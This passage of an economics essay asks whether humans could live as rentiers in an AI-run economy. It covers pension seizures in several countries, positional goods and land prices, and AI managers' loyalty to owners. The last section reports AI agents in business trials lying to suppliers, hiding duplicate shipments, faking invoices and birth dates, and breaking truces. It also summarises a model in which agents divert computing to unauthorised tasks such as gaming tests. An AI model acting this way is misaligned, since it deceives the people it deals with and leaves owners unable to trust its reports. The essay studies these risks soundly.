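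The members still had pensions, because the government moved them all into the state scheme. It promised benefits at least as good as before, but nobody could check whether it kept that promise, because the private accounts had never guaranteed a particular benefit. The money went into a public reserve fund, which was worth 13.3 per cent of output by the end of 2024, according to the OECD. The seizure was also popular. Many Argentines blamed the financial industry for the country's collapse in 2001–02, and in one survey 89.5 per cent supported government control of pensions.

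Argentine retirees had a bigger grievance about their existing state pensions. After the currency collapsed in 2002, the government repeatedly raised the minimum pension but let inflation erode the higher ones. By 2011 more than 400,000 lawsuits over such matters were pending. Bertranou and colleagues cite an estimate that applying the Supreme Court's rulings to everyone would have cost 2 per cent of output a year.

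In Hungary, about 3 million people had private pension accounts by 2010. A worker could expect about three quarters of their pension from the state and the rest from the account. Szikra (2018), in *Reversing Privatization and Re-Nationalizing Pensions in Hungary*, describes how a new government diverted 14 months of contributions to the public system, then announced that anyone who kept a private account would lose their right to a state pension. Keeping the account therefore meant losing about three quarters of the expected pension. About 97 per cent gave up their accounts and returned to a purely public pension, and The Orange Files' *Nationalization of Private Pension Funds* counts only 102,458 people who kept theirs.

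The funds handed over 2.9 trillion forints, or €11.8 billion, according to IPE's *Pension funds transfer €12bn to Hungarian government* (2011). The money went into a new "Pension Reform and Debt Reduction Fund" but did not reduce the debt for long. IPE reported that Hungary went back to the International Monetary Fund for help that November. By 2013 public debt was back at its 2010 level of 82.4 per cent of output. Szikra nevertheless judges the overall effect positive, despite the undemocratic process, because it made the pension system more financially sound and benefits more adequate. People with weaker claims did worse, as the government abolished disability pensions and early retirement and the number of pensioners fell from 2.8 million to 2.2 million in a year.

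On 3 February 2014, every private pension fund in Poland transferred 51.5 per cent of its assets to the state and cancelled the same share of the units in each member's account, according to the European Commission. A saver with 100,000 zlotys kept 48,500 and had to rely on the state pension system for the rest. The transferred assets were worth 153.2 billion zlotys, or $47.8 billion. Most were Polish government bonds, which the government then cancelled, reducing public debt from 57.1 to 48.7 per cent of output, according to Euromoney's *Pension boost provides reprieve for Polish capital markets*. The constitution limits public debt to 60 per cent of output. The government was not really richer, because it had replaced a debt to savers that counted towards the limit with a pension promise that didn't. The OECD warned that the changes could reduce future pensions that were already low, IPE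 reported.

Eighteen countries had wholly or partly reversed pension privatisation by 2018, according to *Reversing pension privatizations*. In Argentina, Hungary and Poland, the pension savings belonged mainly to people still working, so the governments could compensate them with promises that would fall due years later.

### How rich democracies cut pensions

During its debt crisis, Greece cut pensions that people were already receiving. Some fell by as much as 50 per cent, according to European Pensions' *Greek govt could owe pensioners billions after historic cuts ruled unlawful*, and the cuts affected 2.5 million people. The courts protected retirees only in part. As *Judicial Review of Pension Cuts* explains, judges accepted the cuts of 2010 and 2011 because the state was in immediate danger of financial collapse. They struck down the 2012 cuts because that danger had passed and the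 government had not produced a proper study to justify them. In 2020 the court ruled that for the period from 2013 to June 2015, only pensioners who had already gone to court by then could claim back pay, according to Keep Talking Greece (2020). Pensioners who had not sued by then could still claim for the following 11 months.

Total pension spending in Greece fell by 9.1 per cent between 2010 and 2014, before adjusting for inflation. It still rose to about 17 per cent of output, according to *Greece expenditure on social protection and pensions*, because the economy shrank faster than pensions did. Greek retirees suffered a severe loss even though their share of the country's income rose. In a booming AI economy, people's incomes could grow while their share of output falls.

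None of these governments stopped paying pensions altogether. Outright default seems very rare among rich democracies, and even Greece avoided it. Governments usually make smaller changes. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* lists many that took effect in 2025 or 2026 or that parliaments have approved. Denmark will raise its retirement age to 70 from 2040, Austria gives pensions above €2,500 a flat increase instead of a percentage, and Slovenia is gradually tying pensions more closely to prices than to wages.

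Between 2025 and 2050, the number of older people relative to those of working age will rise by more than half, but public pension spending as a share of output will rise by only about an eighth. Spending per older person will therefore fall by over a quarter relative to output per person of working age. The OECD attributes the slower growth in spending partly to cuts that governments have already legislated for future retirees.

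Slovenia's method would leave pensions far behind average income in a fast-growing economy. If wages rise 1.5 per cent a year faster than prices, a pension that follows prices drops from 60 per cent of the average wage to about 45 per cent after 20 years. If average income rises 18 per cent a year faster than prices, a pension that starts out equal to average income falls to less than 4 per cent of it over the same period. The pensioner can still buy everything they bought at the start, but has gained nothing from the growth. Denmark's method would not work, because a government can't ask people to retire later when nobody will pay for their work.

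### Would machines treat humans as workers treat retirees?

Hanson is right that we rarely kill our retirees and take their belongings. But in Argentina, Hungary, Poland and Greece, the governments that were supposed to enforce people's pension claims reduced them. They usually left people with a tolerable pension, but their reasons for restraint might not apply to AI systems.

Retirees keep their claim on output partly because they vote. People over 65 make up about a quarter of adults in the average OECD country and will make up about a third by 2050, so a government that stopped their pensions would probably lose the next election. The Argentine survey suggests that votes protected retirees' incomes better than owning particular assets did. Under full automation, humans would still be the whole electorate as long as AI systems could not vote, so votes would keep protecting humans if AI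 systems obeyed elected governments. If AI systems stopped obeying, elections would do little to protect humans, because humans would no longer collect taxes or police the streets.

Workers also have a family reason to protect pensions, because they may have to support their own parents if pensions are abolished. The first brain emulations would have human relatives, but other AI systems would not. Developers might train those systems to care about people, and that could work, but the safety of today's retirees is not evidence that it would.

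Workers also expect to grow old and draw pensions themselves. *Pension design and the failed economics of squirrels* (Barr 2021) treats this as a form of reciprocity between generations. Someone who pays 20 per cent of her wages for 40 years gives up eight years' pay. If she then draws 60 per cent of a wage for 20 years, she gets back twelve years' pay. An AI system that never retired would give up the eight years' pay and get nothing back. Ems might retire, which is why Hanson counts on them as allies. Other AI systems that expected newer models to replace them might want protection for obsolete minds, but only if they cared about their own survival and thought that a rule protecting humans would also protect them.

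Retirees and workers share one body of law, and the courts that protect a pensioner's shares also protect a worker's house. The same could be true of humans and AI systems, if AI systems owned property and relied on human courts. But pension law can still single out particular assets or people. Hungary's government targeted one kind of account without touching houses or bank deposits, and Greece's targeted people who had retired. The reader of *Retiring Humans* who thought "human" an easy line to draw was therefore wrong to think that today's societies have no such line. Retirees benefit from the fact that nearly everyone hopes to retire. No AI system will ever become human, so AI systems would feel threatened by a law that targeted humans only if they feared that a similar law might target them next.

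Breaking property rights also hurts the people who do it, because lenders and investors become wary. In Poland, the reform raised fears for the stock market, which had relied on money from the pension funds. But the Argentine and Polish governments went ahead for assets worth roughly 8 to 9 per cent of a year's output, so they evidently expected to lose less than that. AI systems that depended on credit and contracts would face a similar calculation. Those able to seize human assets would have the most to gain early on, while humans still owned nearly everything, and much more than any government that has raided a pension fund.

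## Land prices and positional goods: what could rentier wealth not buy?

Some things would stay out of most people's reach even if their incomes were secure and growing. Robots could build every family a house with a swimming pool, but they could not put every family on the same beach or let every runner win the same race. Who gets such things depends on how rich people are compared with the other bidders, so a shrinking human share of wealth could matter even if everyone could still afford food.

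### Material and positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which people can keep producing in greater quantity, from positional goods, which are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or get worse as more people use them (quoted in Donald Hirsch, *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*). A particular beach is scarce in the absolute sense. The post of chief surgeon is socially scarce because the hospital wants only one, and a quiet country road stays quiet only while few people drive on it.

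Hirsch argues in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that as wants for positional goods become more important, extra output does less and less to give people what they want. The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe*, compared this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, then everyone does, and nobody sees any better.

In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, the economist Robert Frank (2008) emphasizes comparison instead of scarcity. He calls a good positional if its value depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. Tailors can sew any number of suits, but if three candidates for a job all replace their $300 suits with $3,000 ones, each has spent another $2,700 and none looks smarter than the others. Frank (2005) suggests that people evolved to care about relative position because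 even the worst famines left some food, which went to those who had more than their neighbours.

Spending races of this kind could cost rentiers part of their capital. In the earlier saving example, AI systems took 115 years to go from owning a hundredth of all wealth to owning half. If keeping up with the neighbours raised human consumption from 5 to 6 per cent of wealth a year, it would take 92 years. (Competition over who owned the most shares would have the opposite effect.)

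### When everyone's income rises tenfold

Suppose four households each want to rent one of two houses on a bay, and each would pay up to 30 per cent of its income. The Adamses earn $200,000 a year, the Bakers $120,000, the Carters $80,000 and the Davises $50,000. The landlords raise the rent until only two households are still interested, which happens just above $24,000 a year, the most the Carters would pay.

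| | Highest bid now | If all incomes rise tenfold | If the Davises' income rises a hundredfold instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $60,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Baker | $36,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Carter | $24,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Davis | $15,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Rent | $24,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Who gets the houses | Adams, Baker | Adams, Baker | Adams, Davis |

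When all incomes rise tenfold, the rent also rises tenfold, and the same two households live on the bay. In the last column, the Bakers are ten times as rich as before but lose their house because the Davises have become even richer.

The example assumes that people keep offering the same fraction of their income. Strong demand for machine-made goods could hold the rent down, as in Song's model.

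Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, thinks Hirsch was needlessly gloomy about this. Lee accepts that some goods are inherently limited. Growth will never give everyone a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard. But Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejects the idea that growth only raises the prices of scarce positional goods, and the example supports him. The Adamses used to have $176,000 left after rent, and after the tenfold rise they have $1.76 million. Even the Carters, who never get a sea view, can buy ten times as much of whatever machines make.

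### House and land prices since 1870

Land is the positional good with the longest price record. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) combines more than 60 sources into yearly house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012, though some national series start decades later. Adjusted for consumer prices, houses in the 1960s cost on average not much more than just before the First World War, but prices then rose steeply.

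To find out why, Knoll and colleagues treated a house as a bundle of a building and the land under it:

change in house price = (change in land price)^α × (change in construction cost)^(1 − α)

Each change is a multiple, such as 3 for a tripling, and α is land's share of the value of a house, which they set at a half. They had direct prices of residential land for only six countries, so they worked out land prices from the other two series. Between 1950 and 2012, average house prices rose 3.3-fold and construction costs 1.5-fold, which implies that land prices rose about 7.5-fold. Land's contribution to the increase is then

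0.5 × ln 7.5 ÷ ln 3.3 = 84%

The figure would be 76 per cent if land made up a quarter of a house's value, and 92 per cent if land made up three quarters. The calculated land prices closely followed recorded prices in the four countries where they could be compared.

This method attributes to land whatever construction costs don't explain. If a town refuses permission for new homes and existing ones become more expensive, the increase is counted as a rise in the price of land. Some of the 84 per cent may therefore come from scarcity that planning rules created.

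Knoll and colleagues cite a 2015 result by the economist Matthew Rognlie that capital's share of income, after depreciation, rose only in housing and stayed roughly constant in the rest of the economy. The recent rise in that share is therefore poor evidence that machines were already replacing workers. Trammell and Patel use an earlier version of Rognlie's work to make the same point about twentieth-century Britain and France. If we exclude housing and adjust for depreciation and changing prices, capital's share of income there fell when the capital stock grew and rose when it shrank.

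But land has not always gained value as economies grew. Incomes rose a great deal between 1870 and 1950, but the real price of residential land did not. It fell sharply between the wars and regained its 1913 level only in the 1970s, so someone who bought a building plot in 1913 might have waited 60 years to break even. Railways and cars probably helped keep land cheap by bringing more of it within reach of cities.

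House price growth also varied by country. Real prices rose by about 0.4 per cent a year in Germany and about 2 per cent in Australia. Over 140 years, a price would not quite double at the German rate and would rise 16-fold at the Australian rate. In Japan, houses lost value over the last two decades of the data.

### How much do people care about rank?

Positional goods would be a minor worry if people wanted only comfort, but some might accept less in order to have more than others. Researchers have mostly studied this preference by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds.

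In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Answers depended on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes their finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In their 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional. That is encouraging for a rich rentier class, since people seem to want effective medicine more than they want to be healthier than others.

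Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly similar results. Fewer people chose rank over income in larger samples. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. The first option was chosen by 32.8 per cent. The share choosing rank was somewhat lower for housing wealth, and fell to 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for everything except debt, which suggests that the question measures concern for rank.

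Someone might also pick the lower-income world because the gap between people is smaller there. *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) therefore added a world in which everyone earns the same. A respondent might choose among earning $4,000 a month while others average $4,600, earning $3,400 while others average $2,800, and earning $3,400 like everyone else. The table shows the answers of 1,119 Americans.

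| | More for me, but less than others | Less for me, but more than others | The same as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a university entrance test | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Size of house | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Paid holiday | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Size of apartment | 47% | 22% | 31% |

Only about a quarter would give up living space to have more of it than others, although a house is one of the most visible things a person owns. Mageli also tested whether people care more about rank when they have more. For income, the share choosing rank rose slightly, from 40 per cent at around $2,000 a month to 45 per cent at around $8,000. For houses, size made no clear difference, even when Mageli offered homes of 13,500 square feet. We can't infer much from a fourfold range of incomes about people a thousand times richer than today, but these results don't suggest that people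 will soon care only about rank.

These choices have no real consequences for respondents, who may answer politely instead of honestly. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) asked 4,934 Americans to weigh their own income, the average income and what others believed they earned. For example, a person might earn $100,000 and have everyone know it, or earn $90,000 while others believe it is $120,000. Asked directly, people on average preferred to look poorer. But when they were paid for correctly guessing what most others would choose, their guesses implied that people would give up 0.26 per cent of their income to look 1 per cent richer, and 0.16 per cent to make others 1 per cent poorer. In these guesses, being seen as rich mattered at least five times as much as privately being richer.

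The second version removes the embarrassment, but it measures what people think of each other. If most of us overestimate our neighbours' vanity, the guesses will be too high. I would treat the two versions as rough limits.

Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, notes that anyone can become relatively rich by moving to a poorer neighbourhood or country, and that hardly anyone does so for that reason. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* likewise argues that people's choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. Readers of Caplan's essay replied that moving doesn't change whom people compare themselves with, so an American in Manila still thinks about other Americans. They added that someone who leaves a good university to stand out at a weak one loses status overall.

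In *Choosing Your Pond*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017) studied a real choice between rank and money, following 1,080 American medical students as they ranked hospitals for their training. The hospitals paid nearly the same, but in some cities that salary put a doctor much higher in the local income distribution. On average, students would accept living costs about 0.9 percentage points higher to move up one point in the local ranking. But single students preferred the richer cities, perhaps because of the dating prospects there. A hospital's prestige and their career prospects mattered much more to the students than any of this.

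It is less clear that comparisons change how hard people work. In an experiment by Obst (2025), 47 per cent chose more income over shorter hours when the extra income would improve their standing, against 36 per cent when everyone would get the same. But Maus (2024) found that people who saw a peer earning more for a task were less satisfied with their own pay but didn't change how hard they worked.

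People in these studies compare themselves with other people, usually ones they know. A rise in the wealth of AI systems would not change anyone's rank among humans. Chess is a small precedent, since computers have beaten the best players for decades and people still compete to be the human champion. People might mind humanity no longer being first, but none of these surveys covered that.

### Would ordinary houses keep their value?

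Trammell and Patel expect land prices to go on rising as they have since 1950 only at the rarest sites. They point out that little of a house's price usually pays for the land itself. At the price of Montana pasture, a quarter-acre plot would cost $230. The rest of the house's price pays for the building or, in a city, for being near other people, and they expect both to matter less and less.

The table splits the price of an invented $400,000 house in an economy where incomes rise tenfold and robots can rebuild it for a tenth of today's cost. As in Knoll and colleagues' baseline, the building accounts for half the price. The $230 is too small to show.

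| What the buyer pays for | Today | Later, if people still compete for the same districts | Later, if new districts are just as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Nearness to jobs | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Nearness to friends, schools and restaurants | $80,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $820,000 | $20,000 |

The first two rows are fairly safe under full automation, because a better house would be cheap and nobody would need to commute. The outcome depends on the third. Trammell and Patel say little about why being near people would lose its value, and I am not sure it would. People with no jobs might care more about living near their friends. But they could also move together to a new town, which few groups of friends can do while they have different employers.

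Past prices don't show whether land would stay expensive in an AI-run economy. Real farmland prices have more than doubled since 1900, growing only about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than house prices. In the five countries where Knoll and colleagues could compare them, rural and urban house prices both rose strongly after 1970. Rural property should have lagged far behind if cities had become more expensive only because of their jobs, so this suggests that people pay for space and surroundings as well as short commutes. But prices rose while building was slow and expensive, and automation would probably change that.

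Even in the favourable column, the house only doubles in price while incomes rise tenfold. Its owners could live in it as comfortably as before, but they would be disappointed if they had planned to sell it and live on the proceeds.

### Virtual beaches and new land

A common estimate puts the world's coastline at 356,000 kilometres, or about 4.5 centimetres of seafront for each of 8 billion people, though the figure depends on how finely one measures the bays. Machines could make such places less scarce by copying what people enjoy about them or by making more places easy to reach.

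A convincing simulation could give everyone the light, the sound of the waves and an empty shore for the price of some computing. That would satisfy people who want to watch the sea, but not those who want others to know they own the best house on the bay, and the results on looking rich suggest that this motive is real. A virtual world can have exclusive addresses too, but they would still be limited to a few people.

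People can create more top ranks by inventing new contests. A chess player who ranks fortieth in her country may be first in her club. Each contest has only one winner, but people who don't have to work could hold a great many contests. It is unclear whether being the best of twelve people at something obscure would be as satisfying as being the best surgeon in a city.

Faster transport could do more for housing than artificial islands. The area a person can reach in half an hour grows with the square of the speed, from about 700 square kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour to about 70,000 at 300. Railways and cars seem to have held down land prices before 1950, and if cheap, fast travel did the same, it could keep the price of ordinary sites flat through a long boom.

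Planning law could prevent that. A tower that robots can build in a week still needs planning permission, and people whose wealth is in their homes have a reason to vote against new homes. Hirsch's definition covers this kind of shortage, which a government could end without any new technology.

### Owners, tenants and AI buyers

Suppose Ana owns a cottage above a cove and Ben rents the identical one next door for $15,000 a year. Each also has an income of $50,000 a year, which later rises to $500,000. The table shows how much each has left per year. If Ana moves out and rents out her cottage, her figure does not deduct the cost of a home elsewhere.

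| Rent for a cottage | Ben, if he stays | Ana, if she stays | Ana, if she lets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (today) | $35,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| $5,000, because tastes change | $495,000 | $500,000 | $505,000 |
| $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| $1,500,000 | He has to leave | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |

Owning the cottage protects Ana's way of life whatever happens to the rent, which is a better reason to own a scarce site than hoping to get rich from it. The protection is weaker if the government taxes property by its value. At a rent of $1.5 million the cottage might be worth $30 million, and a yearly tax of 1 per cent would take $300,000 of her $500,000. Ben loses the cove and perhaps his neighbours, but he can live very well elsewhere as long as ordinary homes stay cheap.

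The rent reaches $1.5 million only if somebody much richer than Ben wants to live there. That is more likely to be a person than an AI system, because AI systems need power, cooling, minerals and room for solar panels, and would probably bid for deserts and pasture before pretty coves. If they bid up the price of farmland, food would become more expensive. An AI system might buy the cottages as an investment, but it could not charge more than human tenants were willing to pay. If only humans want the view, the rent depends on human incomes, and it makes no difference to Ben whether humans own all the world's wealth or 1 per cent of it. The richest humans could still outbid him, and they would be further ahead of him than they are now if capital income goes mainly to those who already own the most.

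Hanson's warning that rich descendants could lose their sea views to richer rivals therefore applies better to brain emulations than to other AI, because emulations would inherit human tastes. But even emulations could enjoy a simulated sea far more cheaply than a real one. Other AI systems might learn to like human status symbols from their training, or buy them for human owners.

An AI firm could still ruin the cove without wanting to own it. If the firm built a power station on the next headland, Ana would lose her view even though she still owned her land. To prevent this by buying the headland first, she would have to pay more than the site was worth to the firm. Owners of scenic land would need planning rules to protect them, even though the same rules keep other people's housing expensive.

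## Tests of AI systems: would AI managers pass the returns to human owners?

Ana can enjoy her cottage without a manager, but a share in a robot factory pays her only what the factory's managers pass on. In the formula for a stable retirement, *m* is the fraction of returns that managers pass on to owners. If AI systems ran nearly every business, *m* would depend on their competence and loyalty. Researchers have learned a good deal about their competence but much less about their loyalty.

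### Why owners lose control of companies

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that large companies had separated ownership from control. Thousands of shareholders each owned a small part of a railway or a steel company, and salaried managers ran it. The managers could overpay themselves, or spend profits on expansion when the shareholders would rather have received dividends.

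A small shareholder has little reason to stop managers from wasting the company's money. If managers waste $50 million a year, a retired teacher who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company loses $500 a year. If she paid $20,000 for an investigation that ended the waste, she would need 40 years to recover her money, while the other shareholders would receive nearly all the benefit. Auditors, courts and large investors limit such waste today but don't eliminate it.

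Beren expects this problem to get worse with AI managers. Managers already know their own firm well and concentrate on it, while investors spread their money over many firms and can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would also be faster and better informed, coordinate more easily with each other, and work in new industries that their investors barely understood. Humans could therefore lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

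There is also a case for the opposite view. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that firms have to monitor people because most dislike work, whereas developers could in principle build AI agents with no wish to shirk. But developers can't specify everything a manager should care about, just as no contract covers every situation, and nobody can be sure what goals a trained system will pursue. The paper mentions a language model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

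### What happened when AI agents ran businesses

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent had to set prices, keep the fridge stocked and avoid bankruptcy. It struggled, and Anthropic thought this was probably because it lacked suitable tools. For the second phase, Anthropic provided better web search, a system for tracking customers and an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways halved and the shop made a profit, according to The Decoder.

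Customers can also exploit an AI manager. A vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Simulations allow longer trials. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, the best model was GPT-6 Astra, which finished with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

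In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each set up five businesses with real money and ran them without human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and an email address. It had to offer something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot and deliver it within 24 hours, and it could not contact strangers to sell to them. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money.

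| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it did almost nothing. It sold nothing, spent only $65 per business on advertising, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Fable found customers, mainly for funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but its advertising cost more than it earned. Only 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements led to a sale, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

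The losses in the table leave out the cost of running the models, which can be larger than everything else the business spends. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. They had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had never done, Grok 4.5 had spammed about 780 job seekers, and Muse had slept for more than 40 hours in a row. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.)

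AI agents also fall short in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These failures are poor evidence about a fully automated economy, which by definition would have competent managers. Competence is also improving quickly. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter reported that many language models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. The best Grok result on Vending-Bench 2 rose from $35 to $10,537 within a few model versions. If AI managers could run a business well and still failed to pay their owners, the reason would be disloyalty.

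### Lying to suppliers for the owner's benefit

Competent AI agents can still be dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or made one up in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reduced the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

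Its predecessor in the tests, Claude Opus 5, had competed against two other models at the same location. It recognised that fixing prices might be illegal but later proposed similar arrangements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs.

All this dishonesty made money for the owner. Andon tells the agents that it will judge them only on the final bank balance, so an agent that pursues a high score is also working for the owner. The simulation therefore can't show what a manager would do if it wanted something else, such as computing power for a project of its own. Willingness to deceive a supplier is a bad sign, but an agent that does so may still be loyal to its owner.

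The results also show that one model's record is a poor guide to how the next will behave. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests, but GPT-6 Sol did. Opus 5 joined or proposed price cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An owner who stayed with the same developer for decades would in effect have a series of different managers.

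### How patient and cautious are language models?

An AI manager's attitudes to time and risk would affect how much it paid out, and an AI system with wealth of its own would take over the economy faster if it was more patient than people. Researchers can estimate a model's patience by asking it to choose between, say, $100 today and a larger sum in a year, then raising the later sum until the model chooses it. If the model switches at $105, the implied discount rate is 5 per cent a year. Researchers can estimate its caution by offering it gambles instead.

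Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose fairly consistently across such questions, much like the rational agents in economics textbooks. They also cite work that disputes whether models have stable preferences. Because the models were trained on economics textbooks, their consistent answers may only reproduce what the textbooks say a rational agent would choose.

If the answers did predict saving, small differences between them would have large consequences. Under the standard assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, an owner consumes a fraction of wealth each year equal to the discount rate. An AI that switched at $101 would then consume 1 per cent of its wealth a year, as in the earlier example in which AI systems came to own half of everything after 115 years. At $105 it would save at the same rate as the humans in that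 example, and the human share of wealth would stay the same. At $110 the human share would rise.

But a choice between $100 today and more next year is weak evidence of how someone would save. Anyone who can borrow at 5 per cent should prefer $106 next year to $100 today, however impatient they are. They can borrow about $101 now and repay it with the $106. A language model in such an experiment also never receives the money and has nothing to spend it on. And if an AI is managing someone else's money, its instructions may determine how much it reinvests, regardless of its preferences.

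Behaviour in business trials is better evidence, but it varies with the setting. Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, partly because it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). A few weeks later, in the trial with real businesses, it lost money by advertising heavily. The two tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but Fable's caution in the simulation was a poor guide to how it would spend $1,000 in the later trial.

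### Cheating and incomplete reports

Passive owners rely mostly on their managers' reports, so a dishonest report could hide a loss for years. The business trials offer some hints about how honest AI managers would be. Faisal reports that in the trial with real businesses, Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. In the simulated year, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

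The difference between Fable and Neon is encouraging because both are leading models, which suggests that a capable model doesn't have to be dishonest. But the evidence is only a handful of incidents involving websites, customers and suppliers. An agent might be either more honest or less honest with its owner.

If a company's agents did 1,000 tasks a day and cheated in only 1 per cent of them, the owner would have 3,650 cases a year to find. The harm would depend on the task. Ten faked stock counts a day would hardly matter to a large retailer, but one faked audit could hide the loss of the whole company.

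Managers can also mislead an owner without cheating, by leaving out obstacles to their work. Suppose an agent can't open the accounts of one subsidiary and summarises the other nine without mentioning the missing one. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but the owner still gets a false picture of the company.

### Would competition discipline AI managers?

Economists have long hoped that markets would restrain wasteful managers, since a badly run firm makes less money. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether this would work for AI. In the model, each owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity but can't control how the agent uses it. "Diversion" means using capacity for an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software they are meant to measure. The model is about loyalty rather than competence,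 so an honest attempt that fails does not count as diversion.

The agent cares about the firm's profit and also about its score on the unauthorised task. Out of a total capacity *A*, it diverts the amount *b* that maximises

*k* × profit from (*A* − *b*) + score from *b*

where *k* is the fraction of profit that humans can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. The agent stops diverting when another hour of computing would add less to its score than it took away from expected profit.

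Falling wages limit how much computing AI agents divert from their owners. If agents everywhere neglect their work, firms have less use for human workers and wages fall. Each remaining hour of useful AI work then earns more profit, so the agents have a reason to return to it. In an invented example with 100 hours of computing a day, an agent might divert 20 hours if wages stayed fixed and 17 once they had adjusted, which reduces the owner's loss but doesn't eliminate it.

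By contrast, a higher risk of a common disaster makes useful work less attractive to the agent, because a disaster destroys profits but leaves the agent's score intact. Pinter assumes that diversion makes such a disaster more likely. One of his examples of AI agents harming other firms is the 2026 attack on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The same economy can have two very different outcomes. Suppose there is no danger while agents divert fewer than 40 hours on average, but above that there is a 90 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of output.

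| What agents expect from each other | Hours diverted out of 100 | Expected human consumption, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly useful work | 17 | 91% |
| Heavy diversion | 59 | 18% |

In the bottom row, only 28 per cent of profit is likely to survive, so each agent has little reason to work for it, which makes the disaster likely.

The wage mechanism would do little for a rentier class. Under full automation, wages would be a negligible part of a firm's costs, so a further fall could not make useful AI work noticeably more profitable. The prices of goods might still help, because in a version with two industries, more AI in one can make the other's product scarce and valuable enough to draw that other industry's agents back to useful work. Pinter finds that this benefit disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

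Owners in the model can also pay to check what their agents do. If they all do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the improvement. Humans gain more reliably if firms jointly move some spending from new AI capacity to checking, but no single firm has enough reason to do this because much of the benefit goes to others. If one AI controlled many firms, diversion could go up or down, because the AI would take into account both the added risk to its own firms and the reduction in their wage bill.

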